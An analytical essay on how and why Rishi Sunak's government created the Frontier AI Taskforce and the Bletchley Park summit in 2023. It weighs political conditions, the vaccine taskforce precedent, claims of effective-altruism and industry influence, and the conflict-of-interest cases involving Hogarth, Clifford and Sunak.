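Earlier British prime ministers had the same powers and did little with them on catastrophic risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the idea of a London summit to a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 proposed holding a meeting on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The meeting did not happen. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but no policy followed immediately. The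 powers of the office let Sunak act quickly once he wanted to, but his predecessors' record shows that holding it gave him no particular reason to act.

### The precedent of the Vaccine Taskforce

Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, had led the Vaccine Taskforce. In his introduction to her lecture *From Wartime to Peacetime*, Paul Goodman wrote that many people would name her taskforce as the government's biggest success. According to TIME, Clifford helped design the AI Taskforce on the same model in spring 2023. Because of that precedent, ministers probably did not have to argue about whether an outsider should run a unit inside the civil service and answer directly to the prime minister.

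The AI Taskforce could copy only part of the vaccine unit's method. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence attribute the vaccine unit's success to powers that reached across several departments, a willingness to take financial risks, and measurable aims, such as the number of doses delivered by a certain date. AI safety has no equivalent of a dose count. The AI Taskforce also had no power over the companies whose models it wanted to test.

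Kate Bingham's method had worked partly because there was an emergency. Thomas argued in *Kate Bingham’s crisis method needs modifying for 'peacetime' government* that in a crisis money arrives quickly, ministers have to decide together, and everyone understands the danger of doing nothing. Afterwards, ministers' attention moves on and caution returns. The AI Taskforce had to work in those calmer conditions. In May 2024, Hogarth wrote on the AI Safety Institute (AISI) website that his team had overcome "difficulties and bureaucracy", which he left readers to imagine.

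The United States had a similar precedent in Operation Warp Speed, its programme for developing COVID-19 vaccines quickly, yet it placed its AI institute inside an existing standards agency. British ministers also used the vaccine model for many other purposes, and *Mission Possible* (2023), a report on British policymaking, lists initiatives on cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction that followed it. The model helps to explain why the AI unit had an outside chair and a direct line to the prime minister, but ministers could have used it for almost any cause.

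### Sunak's interest in technology

Sunak had worked in California. Ritchie and colleagues think his Silicon Valley connections left him well placed to respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released weeks after he took office. The New Statesman described talking to entrepreneurs about technology as his "happy place".

Sunak's interest in AI mattered because a prime minister has little attention to spare. In Elliott's 2026 interview, *Rishi Sunak On AI*, Sunak said that a prime minister can drive only "a handful of personal priorities" through the system. Officials act faster when they know that an order comes from the top and that someone there will follow up.

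Accounts of the May meeting differ on how far Sunak led on the subject of risk. Sunak recalls that the chief executives came to warn him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that politicians needed to prepare for the dangers. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that, after a polite discussion of the opportunities for the British economy, Sunak surprised his guests by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

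Neither version is fully reliable. The statement came out six days after the meeting, so either Sunak had heard about it early or TIME's informants had combined two conversations. Sunak gave his account three years after the events, when he was an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. But in both versions he took up the subject himself rather than waiting for a ministry to propose it.

A head of government who cares about AI would be the hardest condition to replace. But enthusiasm for technology does not necessarily come with worry about its risks. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, called Sunak a "techno-optimist" who had not yet reconciled his hopes for AI with his concern about extreme risks. Sunak had also approved the March white paper.

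### The approaching election

In an article for the Institute for Government, a think tank on British government, published on the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech, Matthew Gill suggested that Sunak might see AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy, with perhaps less than a year left in office. That could explain why he was rushing into an international summit before his government had settled its own approach to regulation. Gill doubted that Sunak had the political stature to bring world leaders together so late in his term. But he thought Sunak was sincere about the danger, partly because the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

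*Rishi Sunak's three goals for AI summit*, an analysis in The Times that week, argued more bluntly that only one of the three goals had much to do with AI, and that another was to present Sunak as the candidate of the future. He was 43 and comfortable with technology, while Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, was 61. Sunak had given his Royal Society speech in front of his party's slogan, "Long-term decisions for a brighter future".

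Clifford told MPs that the technology was the reason for the hurry. GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. He expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times as much investment, and nobody could predict what they would be able to do. Governments therefore needed to meet before the companies released them. Both explanations fit a summit in autumn 2023, so the date does not help us choose between them.

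An election deadline probably helped, but many leaders face one, and Biden's was only four months after Sunak's. A leader who wants a legacy can also seek it through almost any policy. The Times analysis put AI alongside Sunak's plans to ban smoking, cancel a high-speed railway and abolish A-levels, the exams that English pupils take at 18.

### Britain's search for a role after Brexit

The remaining goal in the Times analysis was to show that Britain had recovered from its "post-Brexit meltdown" and was a serious partner again. In *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?*, Hardman also thought that leading the discussion on AI was partly about the country's identity after Brexit.

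A summit suited Britain's position. The EU can make foreign companies follow its rules because they want to sell to its large market. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) considered whether Britain could have a similar "London effect", and concluded that it would have to rest at first on bringing people together and setting an example. Britain could act as a broker between the United States, China, the EU and the technology companies.

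Some people argued that Brexit had made the initiative possible as well as desirable. In June, The Week's *Rishi Sunak's gambit*, a round-up of press comment, included the view that Brexit was partly why Britain could succeed as a watchdog for AI. The evidence for this is thin, since ministers did not need freedom from EU law to hire researchers, hold a conference or sign a declaration. Grey (2023), who blogs about the effects of Brexit, pointed out that Britain could have proposed itself for the role while still an EU member, and thought it would have been better placed to do so.

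Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw the country's leadership on AI as something of a coup, since few people would have expected it at the height of the Brexit crisis. His Blavatnik School of Government essay, *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, treats Brexit as an obstacle that Sunak overcame. But The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* quoted a Politico report that American and EU allies saw the summit as an "irritating distraction" from their own work.

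American goodwill helped Britain more than being outside the EU did. Sunak said that Biden called Britain a great place for the first summit and agreed to send his vice-president. Before inviting China, Sunak discussed it with Biden, the secretary of state and the national security adviser. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, traces the later partnership on AI testing to Britain's place in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A government that Washington trusted less would have struggled to get American and Chinese officials to sign the same text. But membership in the alliance alone doesn't explain the summit, since Canada and Australia are also members and neither called one.

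### Few opponents at home

Clifford told MPs that the companies able to train the largest models were all in the United States, London or China. The London company was Google DeepMind. Britain therefore had a leading developer but few national champions lobbying ministers for protection from foreign rivals or new rules. It also had safety researchers in or near London.

Meta, an American company, was the main sceptic at Bletchley Park. Martin reported that it sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, to argue for a more optimistic view of AI. Meta still joined the testing agreement, but it gave up little by doing so. Clifford told MPs that, in theory, the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The shortage of domestic developers may have helped the government avoid conflict, but asking for little also helped, and any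 government could do that.

DeepMind's London base gave ministers little power over it because Google owns the company. According to TIME, the government asked the leading companies for their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, but dropped the request after the companies refused. Singapore and Japan later founded their own institutes without a comparable local developer, which suggests that having one was useful but not necessary.

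Party politics gave Sunak little trouble, although the parties disagreed about AI. The politics.co.uk article *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite* (2023) described AI as a new dividing line with Labour. Labour pressed for more action, and its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called Sunak an "inaction man" for refusing to rush into regulation and asked for binding requirements on the most powerful systems. In Sunak's party, the MP Damian Collins wanted to make companies show that their systems were safe, while others objected to inviting China to the summit.

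It is harder to find anyone in Parliament who said the government should ignore frontier risk altogether. Even in 2026, Elliott could see no British equivalent of Bernie Sanders, who was campaigning against data centres from the American left, or Steve Bannon, who was attacking AI from the populist right. This lack of conflict cannot have helped Sunak move much faster, because he did not need the opposition's votes to create the Taskforce. It matters more to whether a later government keeps such a body. In January 2025 TIME reported that Republican hostility to regulation had left the future of the American institute uncertain.

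### Why frontier risk became the subject

Nearly all of these conditions were in place in April 2023, when the Taskforce was still an industrial project. Sunak was already prime minister and enthusiastic about technology, Britain had left the EU, DeepMind was in London, and an election was approaching. By June the Taskforce was mainly about safety. Conditions that stayed the same between April and June cannot by themselves explain this change.

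British politics can explain why the change went so smoothly. Once Sunak wanted a safety unit, he had the authority to redirect an existing unit that had a budget and no long-standing staff to defend its original purpose. The election gave him a deadline. But if the developers and scientists had spent that spring warning him about AI and unemployment, the same conditions could have produced a taskforce on jobs just as quickly.

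The wish to host the world's discussion of AI came before the decision about what to discuss. Members of the 2018 Lords committee wanted Britain to be the host, much as Sunak later did, but they thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines.

That wish may have favoured frontier risk, because a host with little power to set rules needed a subject that others had not made their own. The G7, the OECD and the UN were already discussing AI, and Chatham House noted criticism in June that Britain was adding another meeting to a crowded field. Clifford told MPs that AI had appeared on many international agendas, but that Bletchley Park was the first international meeting of its kind on safety. Frontier risk also let Sunak give government a serious role without imposing immediate costs on British business. These advantages help explain his choice, but they do not show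 who brought the subject to him.

Something like a second trial came in 2026, when Andy Burnham, a Labour prime minister, disbanded the ministry that Sunak had created and set up a new AI Taskforce, which his government also intended to model on the vaccine unit. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) confirms that the new body has a security adviser who holds a senior post at the Institute. But Coleman and Lawrence expected some of the Taskforce's effort to go into getting civil servants to use AI, and they wanted its main mission to be securing British access to advanced models. A different leader from a different party could therefore use the same power and template for other goals.

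### Whether local causes prevent repetition

Every successful policy has local causes, but that doesn't mean it can't be repeated elsewhere. Governments often copy one another. The Taskforce itself was modeled on a method British ministers had used in the pandemic, when there was emergency money and people were dying every day. They applied it to a danger that most voters had never thought about. The new version was less powerful than the original, but it worked well enough to produce a research team within months.

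A defender of the British explanation could reply that the combination was rare even if each part was common. Suppose, for illustration, that seven conditions are each present in half of all countries, independently of one another. Only one country in 128 would have all seven, but a quarter would have any given two. The argument therefore depends more on how many of the conditions a government needs than on how many are listed.

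The evidence suggests that to move as fast as Britain did, a government probably needs an executive that can fund and staff a unit without new legislation, and a leader who treats AI as a personal priority. Brexit, the vaccine precedent, a local developer and a looming election each made things easier or gave Sunak another reason to act, but other countries either had something similar or created an institute without it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) suggests that the Institute may offer a path for governments that lack technical understanding and depend on companies to regulate themselves.

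Campaigners cannot create the second of these conditions at will, but they can look for leaders who already care about technology and prepare a plan to offer them. This is a more modest strategy than expecting any government to respond as Sunak's did.

Britain also had the advantage of going first, which no other country can repeat. After the summit, Gill (2023) judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that the results were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. He also thought that the world had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of leadership, and that its influence might already have peaked. "It is not clear that we can expect to be humoured again," he wrote. Leaders came to Bletchley Park partly because it was the first meeting of its kind, and the next host had to persuade them to attend another.

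## The view that a small network and the AI companies set the agenda

Critics of the summit agreed with its admirers that the government had changed course quickly, but they questioned who was behind the change. Some blamed people with links to effective altruism, who they thought had gained influence over policy without any public debate. Others blamed the AI companies, which they suspected of encouraging talk of distant catastrophes to delay rules on harms their products were already causing.

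If a small network or the AI companies set the agenda, that would be a form of regulatory capture. Aletras, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) wrote that capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees, or a special interest group, instead of the public. Critics often made both accusations at once, but proving each would take different evidence, because a funder who fears that AI will kill everyone and a company that wants to sell it have different reasons to support the same summit.

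### Links to effective altruism

In September 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's investigation "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". The following month The Citizens, a non-profit that does journalism on democracy and data, examined the people around the Taskforce. Byline Times also published its findings as *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

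Paul Christiano, a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, was one of the two researchers with the closest links to the movement. He had led a team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, which became one of the Taskforce's partners. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens took these details from Open Philanthropy's disclosures about the grant. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's organisation.

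David Krueger, one of the Taskforce's first two expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from funders in the movement, including a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money. Neither account explained what the grants were for, and research grants usually pay for a team's work. The Citizens asked why the government had not picked researchers with a different outlook.

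These connections are real, but to support their accusation, the critics would also have to show that these people changed what the government did and that the public had no say in it. The dates count against the claim about influence, because the government announced the advisory board on 7 September, three months after Sunak had announced the summit and started describing the Taskforce's money as funding for AI safety. Christiano and Krueger may have given informal advice before then, but The Citizens offered no evidence that they did.

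Matt Clifford helped to design the Taskforce in the spring, early enough to have influenced the agenda. But The Citizens linked him to an AI company, not to effective altruism. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Entrepreneur First, the firm Clifford co-founded.

The complaint about public debate is easier to support. Ministers had invited comments on the March white paper but gave the Taskforce its new purpose through speeches, press releases and a progress report. The minister for AI explained the new name to the House of Lords 12 days after the Taskforce adopted it.

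Byline Times feared a "neoliberal digital future", but people with very different politics made much the same complaint. In December, a writer for the online magazine Spiked (2023) said "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and thought that Silicon Valley billionaires' money had made fringe beliefs respectable. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, later made a similar accusation about Open Philanthropy's spending in the United States. A spokesperson for the foundation told Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

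### What the ministry did about private interests

Hogarth had owned shares in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models his team would test. In September 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked the ministry what it was doing about his interests.

The ministry's most senior official, Sarah Munby (2023), replied that she and Hogarth had gone through his holdings in detail and signed a statement of the measures they had agreed. She would not publish the statement, which she called commercially sensitive, but she offered Stowell a meeting.

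The ministry, DSIT, eventually published the main terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Officials identified four of his investments as directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from those in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had not asked him to treat it as a conflict.

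The sale price was the value of the shares in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value, including one caused by his own team's work. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had an interest. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but took no part in its decisions about companies within the Institute's scope.

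This answered the question about money fairly thoroughly, but it did not address the complaint about effective altruism, because a researcher's belief that AI might cause human extinction is not a financial interest. The remedy for a narrow range of opinion is to appoint people who disagree, which conflict-of-interest rules do not require.

The public learned less about the rest of the group. The Taskforce had promised that all its appointments would follow the ministry's normal policy on conflicts of interest. When The Citizens asked what this meant in practice, and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, the ministry did not respond.

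Clifford faced similar conditions as a government adviser. DSIT required him to try to sell his stake in Faculty and to take no part in public procurement decisions. Democracy for Sale reported in *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* that he had not publicly declared a position on the advisory board of an AI investment fund. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid and that he had attended none of the board's meetings and had not advised on any AI company. The reporters understood that he had told the ministry about the role.

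Stowell's committee was not reassured, and it devoted parts of its February 2024 report on large language models to regulatory capture and conflicts of interest (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024). Members thought the risk of capture was "real and growing" and that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). They only partly agreed with the campaigners, since they also wanted ministers to pay more attention to AI's opportunities. In May, Computer Weekly reported that Stowell had written again to the technology secretary to complain that the government was doing too little to guard against capture in key public bodies.

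### The shortage of experts

Defenders of the Taskforce replied that there were few other people to hire. Computer Weekly reported that the Taskforce's first researchers had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations. A government that ruled out both the companies and the safety organisations would have found few people able to test a frontier model. The government also needed someone who knew the people running the companies. Clifford told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to each other, but that until 2023 "they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic".

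The advisory board was also more mixed than its critics implied. The UK government appointed Dame Helen Stokes-Lampard, a former chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, alongside Christiano.

This reply holds for the technical posts, but expertise was scarce only because of the work ministers had chosen. A taskforce on the harms of existing AI could have hired from the many people in Britain who knew about discrimination, employment law or policing. The shortage explains the Taskforce's hiring better than it explains why the government chose that work, and it does not explain who was missing from the summit.

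### The suspicion that companies preferred distant risks

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, and the British and American trade union federations, the TUC and the AFL-CIO. They objected to a "closed door event" about the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

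The letter gave examples of people being fired by an algorithm, refused a loan because of their postcode, or subjected to discredited forms of predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, one of the organisers, said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

Some critical groups attended, including the AI Now Institute, which also signed the letter. But the signatories called civil society's involvement "selective and limited". The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* quoted a participant from a non-profit who asked why most of the civil society groups at a supposedly global conversation were American or British. The philosopher Carissa Véliz criticised the prominent role of technology executives, who "by definition, cannot regulate themselves". Sunak ended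 the second day with a public conversation with Elon Musk, which CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* treats as a representative conclusion to the event.

The signatories said little about the companies' motives. The Citizens was more direct, arguing that large technology companies "stand to gain by shifting attention away from their present transgressions" and were also "pulling up the drawbridge" against new competitors. This accusation is true only if the companies preferred to discuss severe future risks, did so because it would delay other rules, and the delay happened.

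There is good evidence that some of these people and companies brought the subject to the government. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman report based on dozens of interviews, described how executives from OpenAI and Anthropic warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. Henry de Zoete, an adviser in Downing Street, learned of the warning and arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, played Sunak a convincing deepfake of the prime minister's voice.

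The evidence about motive is more circumstantial. The AI Now Institute points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but was lobbying against a minor safety provision within 15 months. This makes it look as if he was insincere or soon changed his mind. But it also suggests that safety rules would burden companies, in which case talking about catastrophe was a somewhat risky way to avoid regulation.

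The companies also did not all want to talk about extinction. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then chief lobbyist at Meta, one of the industry's largest companies, complained that the government's focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Perhaps the leading developers hoped for rules that would burden their rivals. That motive is hard to reconcile with a wish to postpone regulation, unless they wanted rules on new frontier models and none on existing products. Britain passed no law on either.

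Müller and Spielkamp offered a subtler version of this view, which does not depend on a conspiracy, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They argued that the possibility of superintelligence does not threaten a company's profits, because either AI stays under control and business continues, or it doesn't and nobody is left to care about profits. A company can therefore fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for immediate harms.

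This explains why a company might find the subject comfortable, but it applies less well to misuse, which made up half of the summit's agenda. If a developer's model helped someone make a biological weapon, the developer would still be in business and could expect lawsuits and strict new laws.

### Whether severe risks crowded out present ones

On 7 September, more than seven weeks before the open letter, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, had warned against defining AI safety too narrowly. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, sorted harms into four groups:

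- accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or discrimination in sifting job applications
- misuse, such as deliberate misinformation
- harms in the supply chain, such as poor working conditions for the people who help to build AI
- structural harms, such as economic power building up in a few companies

They argued that a definition based on extreme risks would in practice leave every existing system out of international rules. They also thought "frontier" was a poor target for regulation because there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was at the frontier, and some people in the industry claimed that no model then in use qualified. A model's danger depends on where people use it, so one far behind the frontier can still do harm in a new setting.

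Even so, Davies and Birtwistle thought the choice "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing models before release, holding developers responsible and consulting the public would help with many kinds of risk at once.

Müller and Spielkamp thought this cooperation was possible in theory but failed in practice because of how some longtermists reason. They use "longtermism" to mean the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Its supporters often compare policies by expected value, multiplying the size of a benefit by the chance of getting it.

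Suppose that humanity could have ten million billion descendants, and that a research project would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. The project would then save ten billion lives on average. No policy that helps people in Britain today could save as many, since the country has only about 70 million people, so this method always ranks present harms below extinction risk. Müller and Spielkamp objected that the probabilities in such calculations are guesses about unprecedented events, and that the method leaves out rights that nobody may trade away.

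Their criticism is serious for anyone who decides everything this way, but the British government did not. Sunak had called loss of control unlikely, and most of the dangers he listed, such as cyber-attacks and fraud, would hurt people who are already alive. A government can also pay for model testing and enforce equality law in the same year. The critics have a better case about ministers' attention, which is the government's scarcest resource.

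Evidence on whether frontier risk displaced other AI concerns in 2023 is thin and mixed. Ministers decided against new AI legislation in March, before they took up frontier risk, so their new interest could at most have distracted them from reconsidering that decision. The AI Now Institute says existential risk "often eclipsed" the harms of corporate AI in policy fights, and cites Clarke's investigation. But an account of who influenced Sunak cannot by itself show which laws he would otherwise have passed.

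The Bletchley Declaration was broader than the critics had feared. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who had criticised the focus on existential risk, said on social media that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in it. At least some of the people most worried about catastrophe did not want that concern to displace other work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that attention to frontier AI "must not detract" from work on human rights, fairness and privacy.

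The academics Hawes and Hall noted in *After the Summit* (2023) that the Declaration's signatories called these present issues critically important but left them out of their resolutions. They thought it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had strongly influenced the agenda. But they did not think it obvious that the summit had held back cooperation on nearer risks, which was going on in other international bodies, whereas cooperation on long-term risks had not seemed imminent anywhere else. They found the complaint about missing civil society groups harder to dismiss.

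President Biden's executive order had covered safety tests, civil rights and workers' interests together. This shows that one document can address all three, and it makes the narrowness of the British agenda look like a choice.

The Institute did some of the work its critics wanted. Sunak's government had asked it to study harms to society, and it invited grant applications on subjects such as bias in AI used by transport or emergency services. In February 2025, when Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute, ministers announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start, although Fortune (2025) pointed out that its earlier work had been broader. This is the clearest case of present harms losing priority, but it came 15 months after Bletchley Park, when a new government was moving away from the language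 of safety altogether.

### Sunak, Clifford and Anthropic

Later career moves revived the suspicion about AI companies' influence. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted jobs for former ministers, set conditions on Sunak's work as a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. According to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), he planned to give the company's leaders his views on the world economy and geopolitics, and to donate his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

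The committee called Sunak "the driving force" behind the summit and accepted that some of his policies could be seen as good for a company like Anthropic. It found no sign that his job with Anthropic was a reward for those policies. He had met Anthropic's chief executive at the meeting with three companies in May 2023, but had never met the company separately while in office. Officials knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic.

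For two years after leaving office, Sunak was not to:

- lobby the British government for Anthropic, or start any contact with it on the company's behalf
- advise the company on bids or contracts with the government
- advise on policies where his role as prime minister could reasonably appear to create a conflict

Those limits ran out in July 2026. A ban on using confidential information from his time in office has no end date.

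Clifford's move caused more trouble because he still held a public post as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, much of it involving AI. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead its work with governments outside North America. He wrote online that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, The Stack reported.

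Officials had known since 31 July and had agreed that Clifford could stay at ARIA if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned two days later.

Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the government would review its rules on moves from senior public roles to technology companies. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told Onwurah that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every fortnight. McDonald had also asked officials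 for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest.

openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI Strategy* (2026) complained that British start-ups would now have to compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to have been their champion. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

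Neither job is much evidence about who set the agenda in 2023. Companies hire former leaders for their knowledge and contacts, whatever they did in office. Despite its links to both men, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the Institute that same month, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The jobs matter more for the future, because ministers who deal with AI companies today have seen that those companies may one day employ them.

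### Access to ministers after the summit

Dunn found that technology companies kept their access to government when it stopped talking about catastrophe. In 2023, Hassabis had briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. In November 2024, he told Starmer's cabinet that AI could help solve the government's problems, and promised economic growth and a more productive state. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" among ministers, who were just learning how hard their jobs were.

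Dunn counted more than £476 million in government contracts for AI consultancy, mostly since 2022. He also counted 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. A lobbyist for a large technology company told him that meaningful regulation was a long way off, and guessed that about 30 parliamentarians had a real understanding of AI.

Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) supports the general picture. The anti-corruption group counted 42 lobbying contacts about AI with ministers in London and Edinburgh and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022. It found that this number had grown eleven-fold in three years, while affected communities were shut out. Some of that growth was inevitable as AI became a larger part of the economy, and a count of contacts does not show what anyone obtained from them.

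This later evidence strengthens the complaint that AI companies have too much access to government. But it weakens the theory that they needed fear of extinction to get that access, because the Starmer government was at least as receptive when they promised growth.

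## How much of the change the safety community caused

Admirers and critics of the British government's actions on AI in 2023 mostly agree that the AI safety community did much to cause them. If they are wrong, campaigners have less to copy than they think, and critics have blamed the wrong people.

The safety community might have influenced the government's decision to spend money on advanced AI, its choice to focus on frontier risk, and the design and staffing of the Taskforce. It probably influenced the spending decision least and the staffing most. Much of the evidence comes from the order of events.

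| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | Ministers first mention the Taskforce |
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the largest models |
| 24 April | Ministers give the Taskforce £100 million |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton reveals that he has left Google so that he can speak freely about AI's dangers |
| 24 May | Three AI company chiefs visit Downing Street |
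| 30 May | The one-sentence statement on extinction appears, with the signatures of scientists and company chiefs |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 12 June | Sunak describes the £100 million as funding for AI safety |

### The decision to spend money

Ministers announced the £100 million before the company chiefs visited, before Hinton's departure from Google became public, and five weeks before the statement on extinction. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause was already out, but ministers had first mentioned the Taskforce before it appeared.

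In its April press release, the UK government said it wanted the Taskforce to make Britain a world leader in foundation models and to act as "a global standard bearer for AI safety". The planned spending, on infrastructure and public services, mostly served the first aim. Pieters (2023), an effective altruist, shared the release on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce* and commented that the main motive appeared to be economic growth. This suggests that Pieters did not know of any successful lobbying for the money by the effective altruism movement.

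Other people had been asking for something closer to what ministers announced. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts advising the government, recommended steps "to increase national capability in foundation models". Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had sat on the council, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had pressed for ambitious AI projects with support from the most senior levels of government (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said he had first tried to advise on the subject "way back" in September, apparently in 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release.

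James Phillips, a former science adviser in Downing Street, gave a different account in *Mind games* (Phillips, 2023). He recalled that researchers at technology companies had told his team they were much closer to superintelligent AI than the public knew, and that some were frightened by it. He wrote that concern about the speed of progress prompted the decision to set up the £100 million Taskforce. Officials may have had this worry in April and kept it out of a press release about growth. But Phillips was writing in October, when the Taskforce had become mainly about safety, and he may have read its new purpose back into the original decision.

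The government also had at least one technical expert early on, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was the ministry's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. Hogarth wrote in his first progress report that Rajkumar had paused his PhD to join in April. But UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he had advised the ministry and its predecessor for two years when he left, which would mean he arrived in mid-2022. On leaving, Rajkumar listed the Institute, the summit and a public computing programme among the things he had spent that time creating. Matt Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for Britain's growing expertise in AI. Rajkumar may therefore have influenced the April decision, but neither his list nor Clifford's tribute mentions it.

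ChatGPT and the wish to compete with other countries are enough to explain the April funding. The safety community may have helped a little, but nothing that had happened by then required its help.

### How the subject became frontier risk

Sunak announced the summit just over six weeks after the government announced the taskforce's funding. Several things happened in between, and journalists at the time disagreed about how much had changed. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, linked the government's new tone to scientists' "apocalyptic warnings" and to panic about ChatGPT. He also noted in the New Statesman that the government was still pursuing light regulation.

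The release of ChatGPT can explain why ministers were thinking about AI, but not why they settled on catastrophic risk. People worried that it would take jobs, spread false information and help pupils cheat. A government reacting only to ChatGPT could have focused on any of these worries instead.

The Downing Street meeting on 24 May is the most popular explanation for the change. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak and his officials in the cabinet room. Chloe Smith, standing in for Michelle Donelan as technology secretary, also attended. According to TIME, Sunak invited the three men to the summit and persuaded them all to let the government test new models before release.

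That account is hard to reconcile with Sunak's own, in which he decided on a summit only after his visitors had left. If he invited them during the meeting, he must already have had a summit in mind, so he cannot have got the idea from their warning. The joint statement that the UK government published that day does not settle the matter, because it does not mention a summit. It contains the phrase "existential threats" but still gives the Taskforce the job of improving public services.

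In a New York Times interview that The Star republished, Sunak recalled the visitors describing AI's profound implications for government, jobs and national security. That conversation could also have left a prime minister worried mainly about unemployment.

The safety community's most direct contribution was the statement on extinction, which the Center for AI Safety organised. It came out eight days before Sunak announced the summit, and the announcement referred to it. But six days before the statement came out, Sunak and the company chiefs had already put their names to a text about existential threats, although he may have heard about the statement by then. An international summit also takes time to prepare, and Sunak needed American support. So the statement probably gave ministers a respectable reason for a summit they were already planning.

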